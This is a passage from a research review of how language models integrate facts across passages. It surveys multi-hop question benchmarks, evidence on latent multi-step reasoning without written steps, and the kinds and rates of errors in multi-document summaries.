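In the second part of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the model which two numbered documents contained the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy in the last block by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, and narrowed the gaps between blocks. When the gold passages were in different blocks, naming only one of them correctly still helped. Naming two wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but did little harm on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NeoQA's questions often need two facts that a model can look up separately, such as two dates, so a wrong hint doesn't disrupt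 a chain of dependent steps. They also note that NeoQA's answer options may help a model recover.

They conclude that the models could connect the facts but had difficulty noticing them. This explains well why accuracy depends on position, but it doesn't explain most of the errors. Pointing the models to two documents also reduces the search from 18 passages to 2, which may make the facts easier to connect, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound on the accuracy lost to missed facts.

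The models also made many errors when given only the passages they needed. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.28% exact match on MuSiQue with all 18 passages and 40.45% with only the two gold ones. Removing the distractors raised its score by 17 points, but it still failed on about 60% of the questions. Exact match overstates the failure rate, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a more lenient score would add 8 to 15 points, which would still leave roughly half of the answers wrong. Some of these errors must be failures to connect the two passages, and others may be misreadings of a single passage.

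*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* evaluates a system that organizes documents into a graph of facts and retrieves from it, and classifies 73% to 84% of the errors as reasoning failures. On HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the retrieved text contained the answer for 77% to 91% of the questions, but accuracy was only 35% to 78%. However, a model can overlook an answer that is in its context, so if the reasoning category covers every error made when the answer was retrieved, it also includes missed facts. The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues may largely be about how to separate missed facts from reasoning failures.

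One of the five models, Qwen3-8B, can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In that mode, according to the main text of Zhang's paper, it did as well with all 18 passages as with only the two gold ones, though an appendix reports some loss on MuSiQue. On NeoQA it wrote about six times as much as without reasoning. The improvement probably comes from going back over the passages, which gives the model several chances to notice a fact. Zhang and colleagues found the same position effects in a 32-billion-parameter model without this mode, but they tested nothing larger. The strongest current models reason at length before they answer, so position probably matters little to them with only 18 passages.

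### Where a chain breaks

Questions whose every step has a known answer make it easier to study failed connections in isolation. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 such questions, each with four hops. One asks which political party was founded in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* a certain number of years before 1968. That number equals the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, there are 35 possible committees, and the party is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

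*Omanic* extends two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from Wikidata. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new steps, and every question has at least one step that involves counting or calculation. Ten students then checked each step and its answer, corrected mistakes and rejected weak questions. The prompts listed in the paper include no passages, so the models apparently had to recall the facts. This makes *Omanic* a poor test of reading, but it means that wrong answers can't come from missing a fact in the text. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the right answer from four options 73.1% of the time.

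Gu and colleagues asked the steps one at a time, giving the model the correct answers to earlier steps or having it rely on its own answers. When models answered directly and relied on their own earlier answers, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time. With correct earlier answers, the error rate was 4.7 points lower, at about 28.3%, but still well above that of any earlier step.

Chains break most often at the last hop, but errors carried over from earlier hops explain only about a seventh of the failures there. Gu and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes more fragile in later hops. The results could also mean simply that the last steps of these questions are harder. In the *Candida* question, the last step requires a model to subtract 35 from 1968 and know which Irish party was founded in the resulting year, while the first requires only the author of a well-known play. Testing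 whether position in the chain matters by itself would require putting equally hard steps at different points.

A second analysis by Gu and colleagues measures failed connections more cleanly. They sorted the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when asked them separately. When a model got all four steps right, it still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly if it had to reply at once. In the other 40%, it could supply every fact but didn't reach the answer. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the true share of failures to connect the facts is probably higher than 40%. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, but it didn't help when the model had three of the four steps wrong.

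### Gathering many facts

People rarely ask questions like the one about *Candida*. More often, they want to know something that requires checking a long list. Tomer Wolfson and colleagues, including Trivedi of MuSiQue, built a benchmark of such questions, described on the University of Pennsylvania's *MoNaCo* page (2026). They asked crowd workers to imagine a particular kind of person and write questions that would interest that person. One question is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Answering it means checking every party in every country, which requires the equivalent of 719 Wikipedia pages.

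The benchmark has 1,315 questions. Annotators broke these into more than 90,000 intermediate questions, answered them and attached the supporting evidence. On average, a question draws on 43.3 evidence documents, but the median is 12, so a minority of very large questions pulls the average up. A "document" here is usually a table (67.8%) or a single sentence (29.5%).

Questions like these require *aggregation*. A model following a chain can't look up the next fact if it misses one, but most of the facts in aggregation don't depend on each other. Knowing who leads one Danish party doesn't help anyone find the leader of a Spanish one. The difficulty is in finding all the items and keeping track of them. If a model independently finds each item with a probability of 95%, it finds all of them 54% of the time when there are 12 and only 11% of the time when there are 43. Its F1 would still average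 about 97 if it added nothing false, so scores that give partial credit are a poor measure of how often a model finds every item.

Of the 15 models that Wolfson and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2%, but it answered only 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Accuracy fell considerably as the number of intermediate answers or evidence documents grew. When the models were given all the evidence and nothing else, their scores rose 10 points over answering from memory, but only to 58.7%. That figure presumably excludes o3, which scored higher overall. When a keyword search supplied the documents instead, the models did worse than with no documents, although the prompt told them to ignore anything irrelevant. These models are from 2025, and their successors would probably score higher.

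Supplying the evidence removes the search through distractors, but the remaining errors may not all be failures to combine information. A model with dozens of tables to read can also overlook a row, and *MoNaCo* doesn't separate this from miscounting. Missed facts are harder to distinguish from failed connections when there are 43 documents than when there are two.

Aggregation questions mainly test whether a model is thorough. To answer the question about party leaders, a model has to combine facts that no single passage contains, but it can collect them one at a time, so disconnected reasoning works well. Most large questions also contain short chains, which test whether what a model reads in one place changes what it looks for in another. In this example, the model has to identify the parties in a country before it can look up their leaders.

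A low Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) also doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut here. Removing the evidence on one small party usually won't change the comparison between left and right, so even a model that read everything carefully would have a low BNR.

### Evidence scattered by an author

*MoNaCo*'s questions are natural, but annotators collected the evidence in separate pieces. In a report or novel, the author decides where the facts appear, and many of them matter only in light of something much later. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WILDTRACE*, built a benchmark from 214 such sources, including technical incident reports and lesser-known literary works in English and Chinese. They reversed the usual order of construction by leaving the wording of the questions until last. A program, with help from language models, first extracted facts and the relations between them from each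 source, then searched for sets of distant passages that together supported a conclusion.

Chen, Liu and colleagues used checks similar to those of MuSiQue and REALHOP. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the document, which eliminated 38% of the candidates, and questions that needed only part of the evidence. They also required that strong readers could answer each question when given the relevant passages. Of 3,506 candidates, 481 passed.

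One question, about a novel of roughly 950,000 tokens, requires comparing two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. Early in the book, Jack Tanerton seems disobedient because he goes to sea after his aunt burns the letter forbidding him to sail. About 70% of the book's length later, Mamie Lee comes home with a child and cannot prove she is married until her husband returns with the certificate and explains why his letters never reached her. A full answer has to say that Jack's aunt deliberately suppressed the letter, while Mamie's proof was missing and her husband's letters went astray.

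Two of the models failed this question, each in one of the ways described above. GPT-5.1 found parts of the first story but missed most of the second, and scored 45.7 out of 100. Qwen3.7-Plus kept the shared theme but merged the burned letters, the missing certificate and the lost wartime letters into one general misunderstanding, and scored 36.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the two causes apart and scored 96.7.

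Three language models graded the answers against a list of required facts and relations, giving partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the 18 systems, 75.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.0%. All three of these systems now have stronger successors. Most systems did best on sources of up to 128,000 tokens and worse on those of 724,000 to a million, though the decline was gradual and some scores rose from one length to the next. Systems whose context window was too small for a source got no credit for it, which lowers some of the averages for long texts.

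The type of relation between the passages made a large difference. These are averages over all 18 systems:

| What the question requires | Average score |
|---|---|
| Finding the one thing that meets several scattered conditions | 70 |
| Comparing two cases | 61 |
| Following a chain, ordering events, or explaining causes or observations | 53–54 |
| Working out what would have happened otherwise | 49 |

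We would expect this order if intersections and comparisons require less integration than chains do. Partial credit may exaggerate the pattern, because a model that finds one side of a comparison earns some points without comparing anything.

The scores don't show whether a model missed a fact or failed to connect the facts it found. However, a strong reader could answer every question when given the relevant passages, so if an equally strong model fails when given the whole novel, the extra text is the most likely reason. It may have caused the model to miss a fact or made the facts harder to keep apart. A model weaker than those readers could also have failed at the reasoning.

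### Look-alikes and where they stand

Long texts are hard for several reasons at once, so testing a model on a novel can't isolate which ones matter. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies them one at a time in an artificial task. The model receives about 128,000 tokens of random letter strings, around 26,000 "words", and has to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The task isolates search because there are no facts to combine.

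The table shows the percentage of lists that three models got right, out of 100 per version, with their reasoning set to high.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| With eight near-misses scattered through the text | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With the same near-misses close to the right answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |

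A near-miss is a run of five words with two neighbours swapped. Eight of them were enough to ruin the models' scores when spread across the text, but did no harm when clustered together. Jain and Velingker suggest that the cluster forms a distinctive region where the model can look closely and compare the candidates. The fourth task is harder because the model has to check the whole list to be sure that a run is the longest, whereas a model looking for any run of five can stop when it finds one.

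The number of items to search also matters, even when the text stays the same length. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words to fit 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. For both scores, the model could write up to 128,000 tokens, eight times the usual limit.

Models failed mostly because they used up their 16,000 tokens of output, so a low score partly measures how much searching fit within that limit. Allowing more output raised GPT-5.4's scores on every version, but it still scored lower on the harder versions than on the basic one. When models gave a wrong answer, they never got even the first word right, so they had failed to find the run rather than miscopied it.

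The random strings also cause part of the collapse. When Jain and Velingker repeated the test with words from real documents, the scattered near-misses lowered Opus's score from 61 to 49, left GPT-5.4's at 36 and didn't lower Gemini's, which was already at 6. Near-misses in ordinary prose may be less damaging than the table suggests.

These findings qualify the conclusion that distance doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues moved the right passages and left the distractors in a fixed order, whereas Jain and Velingker kept the right words together and moved the competing ones, which greatly affected performance even in models that reason at length. The false chains in multi-hop benchmarks are also near-misses, each differing from the true chain in a single detail, so their position in the text may affect the score as much as how convincing they are.

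### Questions that give away the route

Most of the chain questions described so far spell out the steps needed to answer them. The wording of "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" shows that the model should find the president first and then the successor. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Demystifying Deep Search* that with such wording, the model only has to carry out a given plan. They call this path-hinting and give the example "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?"

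Newer search benchmarks describe the answer rather than the steps that lead to it. For example, they might describe a radio presenter and former footballer whose wife is at least 20 years younger and stood as a Labor candidate in 2007. Song and colleagues call this specification-hinting, since the model can filter people by the listed properties until only Graham Cornes remains. Their own version of the question is simply "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

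A model can find Kane's father in one hop if a page on Kane names him, so Song and colleagues also had to change the environment. In their 2025 preprint, they started from ordinary questions that Wikipedia answers directly, removed the direct link, and found the shortest remaining route between the pages. Here the route runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. They hid each name on the route everywhere in the encyclopedia except on the page just before it, so a model can learn about Nicole only by opening Chad's page.

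A question was then kept only if a language model failed to answer it without evidence, succeeded with all the evidence, and failed again when any one piece was missing. After people checked the questions too, 200 remained, each requiring two to four hops, and these make up WebDetective. The evidence doesn't always prove the answer. For example, the clues that lead to Graham Cornes show only that he is probably the father, since brothers may have different fathers and a stepmother may remarry.

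Song and colleagues gave 25 models up to 40 tool calls to search this altered Wikipedia. The best, o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered 50.5% correctly. These models are also from 2025.

The test separates finding facts from using them. For each question, Song and colleagues recorded which pages the model had opened and asked it directly about any fact on the route that it hadn't seen. They also counted the evidence as sufficient if the opened pages supported the answer by another route. By this measure, GPT-5 had enough evidence for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 36% of the questions for which it had enough evidence. When it lacked evidence, it rarely said so.

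Song and colleagues attribute these failures to forgetting, where a model doesn't use something it can recall when asked directly, and distraction, where it can answer from the clean evidence but not from the cluttered record of its own search. Averaged over all the models, forgetting was more common by about 10 points, and they conclude that it matters more. For the strongest models, however, distraction was more common. Among the questions for which it had enough evidence, GPT-5 was distracted on 33% and forgot something on 18%. o3-Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed smaller differences in the same direction, so distraction may be the more lasting problem.

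The effect of the missing hints is harder to judge because the paper's main results don't include the same routes asked with hints. The low scores could also come from the hidden names. A person looking for Kane's father would have little reason to read about his brother's stepmother, so a model that gives up there isn't necessarily bad at combining facts. WebDetective measures how well a model finds the relevant pages as much as how well it combines what they say.

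Path-hinting still limits what MuSiQue and REALHOP can show. A high score on either means that a model can follow a route laid out in the question, provided that its answers depend on every hop. Someone reading five reports to find out what they jointly imply has no question that lays out the route, and has to notice that a detail in one report bears on a detail in another.

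## Must a model write out the steps to combine facts?

A model can combine the facts needed to answer a question without writing out the steps. When asked who succeeded the first president of Namibia, it may first write that the president was Sam Nujoma, or it may immediately answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba". If an immediate answer is right, the model either combined the facts internally, which researchers call *latent reasoning*, or used a shortcut. A model incapable of latent reasoning can get such a question right only through a shortcut, from memory or by luck, so its immediate answers provide no evidence about its ability to integrate facts.

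It also matters whether the model recalls the facts or reads them in the supplied text. Benchmarks such as MuSiQue supply the facts, but most experiments on latent reasoning rely on recall, so results from one kind of test may not hold for the other.

The strongest models can now combine two or three recalled facts, and sometimes more, without writing out the steps. They do this less reliably than when they write the steps out, and small models mostly fail at this.

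### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models from the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and also asked for each fact on its own. The models often knew both facts but missed the composed question. The *compositionality gap* is the share of such failures:

gap = (both steps right, whole question wrong) / (both steps right).

A model that knows both facts behind 100 questions but answers only 60 of them correctly has a gap of 40%. The gap persisted up to the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The same measure, extended to four hops, gives a gap of about 40% on *Omanic* when models answer immediately.

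Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in models newer than GPT-3 on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth, or from a word to the Spanish for its opposite. Across the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of about the same generation that reasons at length before it answers. The two models may differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The difference was smaller between DeepSeek's models, with a gap of 41% for the ordinary model and 31% for the reasoning model.

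Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at how a small Llama model arrived at its right answers. They used the logit lens, which translates the model's internal state after each layer (one stage in its computation) into the words that the state most resembles. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite showed up in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never showed up, even when the year was right, so the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year.

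The director might still have been present in a form the logit lens can't detect, though a second decoding method gave similar results. Taken at face value, the finding means that a model can have learned both facts and correctly answer the question that combines them without using one fact to find the other. Models tended to answer this way when roughly the same shift in their internal space of word meanings led from every question to its answer.

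### Recalled facts without the shortcuts

A model that answers without writing out the steps may only be remembering that the first and last entities appeared together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024; not the Yang of the HotpotQA paper) tried to exclude this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, in 1984. But a model could get this right without combining the two facts, because training text often mentions Johansson and the United States together, and "United States" is a good guess for any question about a country.

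"Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?" (Yang et al., 2024) builds about 100,000 test questions from pairs of linked facts in Wikidata. It drops every question whose first and last entities appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora, which leaves 7,232 questions. To catch guessing, it also asks each question with the name removed ("In the year the person was born...") and ignores a model's right answer if the model could give the same answer to this version. It also discards replies in which the model wrote down the intermediate step.

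When GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 7.6% of the questions correctly if it answered immediately and 92.8% if it wrote out the steps. Averaged over the models, scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions. The precautions would also have removed most of the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used, since in 85% of them the celebrity and the answer appear together in a single public corpus.

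However, the 7.6% depends heavily on the mix of questions. GPT-4o got 84.5% right when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall score is close to the score for years. The 84.5% comes from only 166 questions, but a test with more country questions would have made GPT-4o look good at latent reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined.

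In a few cases, there is very strong evidence of latent reasoning, in which a model combines facts without writing out the steps. The complete training data of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is public, so researchers can check that the person in a question and the answer never appeared in the same stretch of text. Out of 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point in its training and wasn't likely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of these, it learned the separate facts before the combined answer.

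Another way to rule out memory is to train a model on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and trained four models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 chains, the training data included the combined question (for example, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?") so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

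The models learned the separate facts perfectly and answered most of the 243 new combined questions correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a model works through its layers in a fixed order, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has found Hay. If facts sat in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so this problem alone would still leave accuracy around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also made Llama store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in its upper layers, and accuracy stayed at chance.

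The same models could, however, often combine an invented fact with one from their ordinary knowledge. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language without writing out the steps. The models also combined two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that tests on real facts can overstate a model's ability because it may remember the answer, while tests on invented facts can understate it because nobody trains a model that way in practice.

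In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born.

They then added training text that combined facts, but only for some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions reached 76% for those people with the best mixture, but never rose above 2% for everyone else. Text that named the friend as well as the friend's birthday didn't help by itself. The models needed to see the combination with the friend left unnamed. Such text probably states the answer outright, so some of the 76% may be recall. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather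 than a general way of combining facts. Their models are tiny by current standards, with at most 774 million parameters.

### Why the last fact is out of reach

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that moved passages around in a context, offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts written as symbols, plus many two-hop chains made from 95% of those facts. The model saw the remaining 5% only as separate facts. The table gives accuracy on new two-hop questions. The looped model is a modified version, explained below.

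| First fact appeared in training | Last fact appeared in training | Ordinary model | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, real facts in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In chains | In chains | Learned | 100% | 100% |
| Only alone | In chains | Learned later | 97% | 98% |
| In chains | Only alone | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Only alone | Only alone | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The outcome depends on whether the last fact has been part of a chain before. In all four cases, the model's lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up the last fact from an internal representation of that entity. But when a model learns a fact in isolation, the entity's name is in the input, so the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers only convert the result into an output word. The upper layers never learn to look up that fact. The lower layers can, but they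 have already run by the time the bridge entity is known.

Two repairs support this account. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, with internal representations in place of the names, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. The other repair was the looped model, which runs its input through the same four layers twice, so the bridge entity from the first pass goes back into the layers that hold the facts.

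This may also explain why rearranging the layers didn't help in Balesni and colleagues' experiment. The upper layers stored the birthplaces, but they had learned them from sentences that contained the person's name. It also fits the success with Kevin's programming language, because the last fact, who created Python, must have appeared in many combinations in ordinary training text. If this explanation is right, it should be harder to combine a familiar first fact with an invented last one.

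Writing out a step would work much like a loop. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of the input for the next word, and the model can look up Hay's birthplace from the bottom layer as it did in training.

### What stronger models can do

The models in these experiments are small or come from 2024, and models have since become much better at combining recalled facts without writing out the steps. In a test from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions with no written steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and the answer is radon because he died at 86.

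The questions chain real facts that have little to do with each other, so no training document is likely to contain the combined answer. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The test also avoids descriptions that work as names. "The 17th US president" is such a common label for Andrew Johnson that a question about his birthday would need only one hop. The models also had the facts they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Without written steps it did worse than Opus 4, so its compositionality gap on two-hop questions was above two-thirds.

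The models got these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. The numbers contain no information but give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini's figures are also somewhat uncertain because it has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test started the model's reply for it and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. Reasoning that the interface didn't return could have inflated the scores, but it should also have helped on four-hop questions, where Gemini and all the other models scored near chance.

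Later models do better. GPT-5.6 Sol can answer questions of about two or three hops with no written steps, and GPT-6 Astra questions of about four or five, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure. These are rough estimates and do not come from the January test. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which cites press reports from shortly before Astra's release, the model uses a technique called "recurrent depth". If this means running the same layers several times, as the name suggests, we would expect this improvement from the results of Zhang and colleagues, since each pass is another chance to look up a fact.

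### Facts in the text

In a multi-hop benchmark, the passages supply the facts, and models did surprisingly poorly in one test of this kind. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what is arguably the simplest two-hop question possible, using a text of seven sentences. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, for example that Ann was born in 1987. Three more each pair a new person with one of them, for example that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

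The names and years are random, so a model can't answer from memory. If it ignores the link between Bob and Ann, it can only guess among three years and will be right a third of the time. This makes the task a cleaner test of whether a model can combine facts than most of the benchmark questions, though a far less natural one.

Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens of web text. They included Transformers, the standard design for language models, and several alternatives. Without any background text, all of them could repeat a birth year stated in the prompt at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop question, the Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and every other model stayed within five points of guessing. If a model guesses on the questions it can't solve, a score of 50% means that it solves only about a quarter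 of them. Most of the 8-billion-parameter Transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the sentences. Changing the wording, or asking about cities or colleges instead of birth years, made no real difference.

Allen-Zhu concludes that if models of this kind can't answer the birth-year question, differences between their scores on any benchmark, including multi-hop ones, probably reflect almost no two-hop reasoning. Such a model may still answer many HotpotQA questions correctly without writing out the steps, but nearly all of those answers must come from shortcuts, memory or luck.

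### Why the two results are compatible

One model can work out the element whose number is Tesla's age at death, while another can't find Bob's birth year in seven sentences. The most important difference between them is in size and training. Allen-Zhu's models are small, and they are *base models*, which have had general training on text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are much larger and have had both. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill. The January test shows a similar trend for recalled facts, where even GPT-4 rarely succeeded.

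The tasks also make different demands, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. To combine recalled facts, a model must have stored the last fact where its upper layers can access it. To combine facts in a text, it needs no stored fact, but it must find the sentence about Bob, carry the name "Ann" from there to the sentence about Ann, and do all this before it produces a word. Karmim and colleagues treat the two as separate problems because, in earlier studies they cite, models that failed to combine recalled facts had no such trouble with facts in the prompt.

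The strongest evidence that large models can combine facts from a text without writing out the steps comes from a variation on the January test. Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of the winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics by year, so it didn't have to recall anything. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, it correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, which is far better than it did from memory. But looking up exact matches in a neat table is easier than reading prose, and the result may not carry over to passages where the links are less obvious.

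Size isn't the only factor in whether a model succeeds, however. Balesni and colleagues tested models that could combine two invented facts from a prompt, including some with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Those models had been through the later training, and the team had also trained them on examples of combined questions. Allen-Zhu similarly recommends including simple two-hop examples early in a model's general training, because the skill is harder to add afterwards.

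When a current model immediately gives the right answer, it may well have combined the passages, but it may also have used a shortcut, and its speed doesn't show which. The better test is still to delete the evidence for a hop or add a competing path, whether or not the model writes anything first. Written reasoning does make models more accurate, because they don't have to do a lookup that their upper layers can't perform, and because they can return to the passages, which is probably why a reasoning model was less affected by where the facts appeared. Written steps also name a bridge entity that a reader can check in the sources, but they don't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

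## What goes wrong in summaries of several sources, and how are they checked?

A summary of several sources is harder to grade than an answer to a multi-hop question. The model chooses which facts to report and combine, and there is no short reference answer to compare the summary with. A summary can also fail without stating anything false, by leaving out something important.

### The kinds of error

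The simplest error is a statement that none of the sources supports. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of a news story in which the condition of a basketball player named Odom was unknown. A model generated a summary in which he was found dead in a helicopter crash in Nevada.

Models also attach real facts to the wrong thing. Another story in the same paper was about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898 and died a few weeks after turning 117. The summary gave the birth date as the date of death. That date appears in the story, so a check that only searched for it would pass the sentence.

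A model summarizing several sources can also attach a fact to the wrong one. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call this misattribution. The cited document doesn't support the statement, although another document the model read might.

When sources disagree, a model's summary may hide the disagreement. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting accounts of history, gives the example of two sources that report 15,000 and 1,500 casualties. A model that averages them would report 8,250, which neither source supports. A good summary would give both numbers and attribute each to its source, without necessarily treating them as equally credible. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites similar findings from reviews of scientific studies, where models may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

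Overgeneralization, such as turning one person's opinion into a general claim, is harder to spot because the summary stays close to the source. A single word can cause it. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), checkers judge whether words like "only", "significant" and "most" match the strength of the source. A summary can also be too narrow, as when it mentions only one bank but the document discusses banks and government agencies.

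The last error is omission. Every summary leaves out most of the material in its sources, so an omission is an error only if the missing fact matters to the reader. For example, the buyer and the seller in a contract may want different summaries of it.

### How often models make these errors

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, measured errors in summaries of up to ten documents. To know exactly what the texts contained, they used an existing collection of 500 artificial news articles and 500 artificial conversations, each about 750 words long. Its creators generated the documents around short points called insights. Each insight appears in several documents, and no insight contradicts another, so the study can't show how models handle conflicts.

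Belem and colleagues formed groups of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents that shared insights on some subtopic, and used 500 groups of each size. They asked each model to list in bullet points what the documents contained about the subtopic. GPT-4o-mini then compared the bullet points with the known insights to measure *recall*, the share of the insights that the summary includes, and the *hallucination rate*, the share of the bullet points that match no insight.

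The study tested 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Average hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 45% on news and from 52% to 75% on conversations. As the number of documents grew from 2 to 10, the models mainly left more out. Recall fell considerably, but the hallucination rate stayed within about five percentage points for every model except Gemini, whose rate rose by up to ten.

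A rate of 75% does not necessarily mean that the models invented most of what they wrote. To see what the errors were, Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullet points by hand, from over 150 summaries that each covered two documents. The table shows their results for news, as a percentage of each model's errors. One error can count in several columns.

| Model | Uninformative | Ignores the instructions | Distorts a detail | Fabricated |
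|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.5 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 52.7 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7 | 23.4 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0 | 72.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 53.3 | 86.7 | 36.4 | 3.3 |

Most of the errors were bullet points that merely restated the subtopic, repeated another point or were off topic. These are flaws, but few readers would call them hallucinations. Distorted details, such as overgeneralizations, are more serious. The percentages are rough because each model made only 25 to 60 errors in this sample.

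The automatic comparison also marked some correct points as errors. Belem and colleagues found that this happened mostly when a model merged two insights into one, because the method matches each bullet point with a single insight. So the method can penalize a model for combining insights, as a good summary of several sources should.

In a second version of the task, the models had to list only insights that the documents shared. This requires a simple form of integration, because a model has to notice that two documents make the same point. Hallucination rates rose by about 10 percentage points on news and 4 on conversations. In the hand check, more than half of the errors in this version were insights that the documents didn't share.

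Belem and colleagues also asked models to summarize subtopics that fitted the general theme but never came up in the documents. They told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama did best, declining 71% of the time on news. Models declined less often as the number of documents grew.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on newer models, which would probably do better. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from research agents, which search for their own sources before summarizing them.

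### Following a research agent from plan to report

A research agent plans what to look for, searches the web, and takes notes, repeating these steps until it writes a report with citations. Zhan and colleagues argue that checking only the final report can't show where an error began, so their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, covers every stage. Half of its 100 requests are for open-ended reports, and the other half have short answers.

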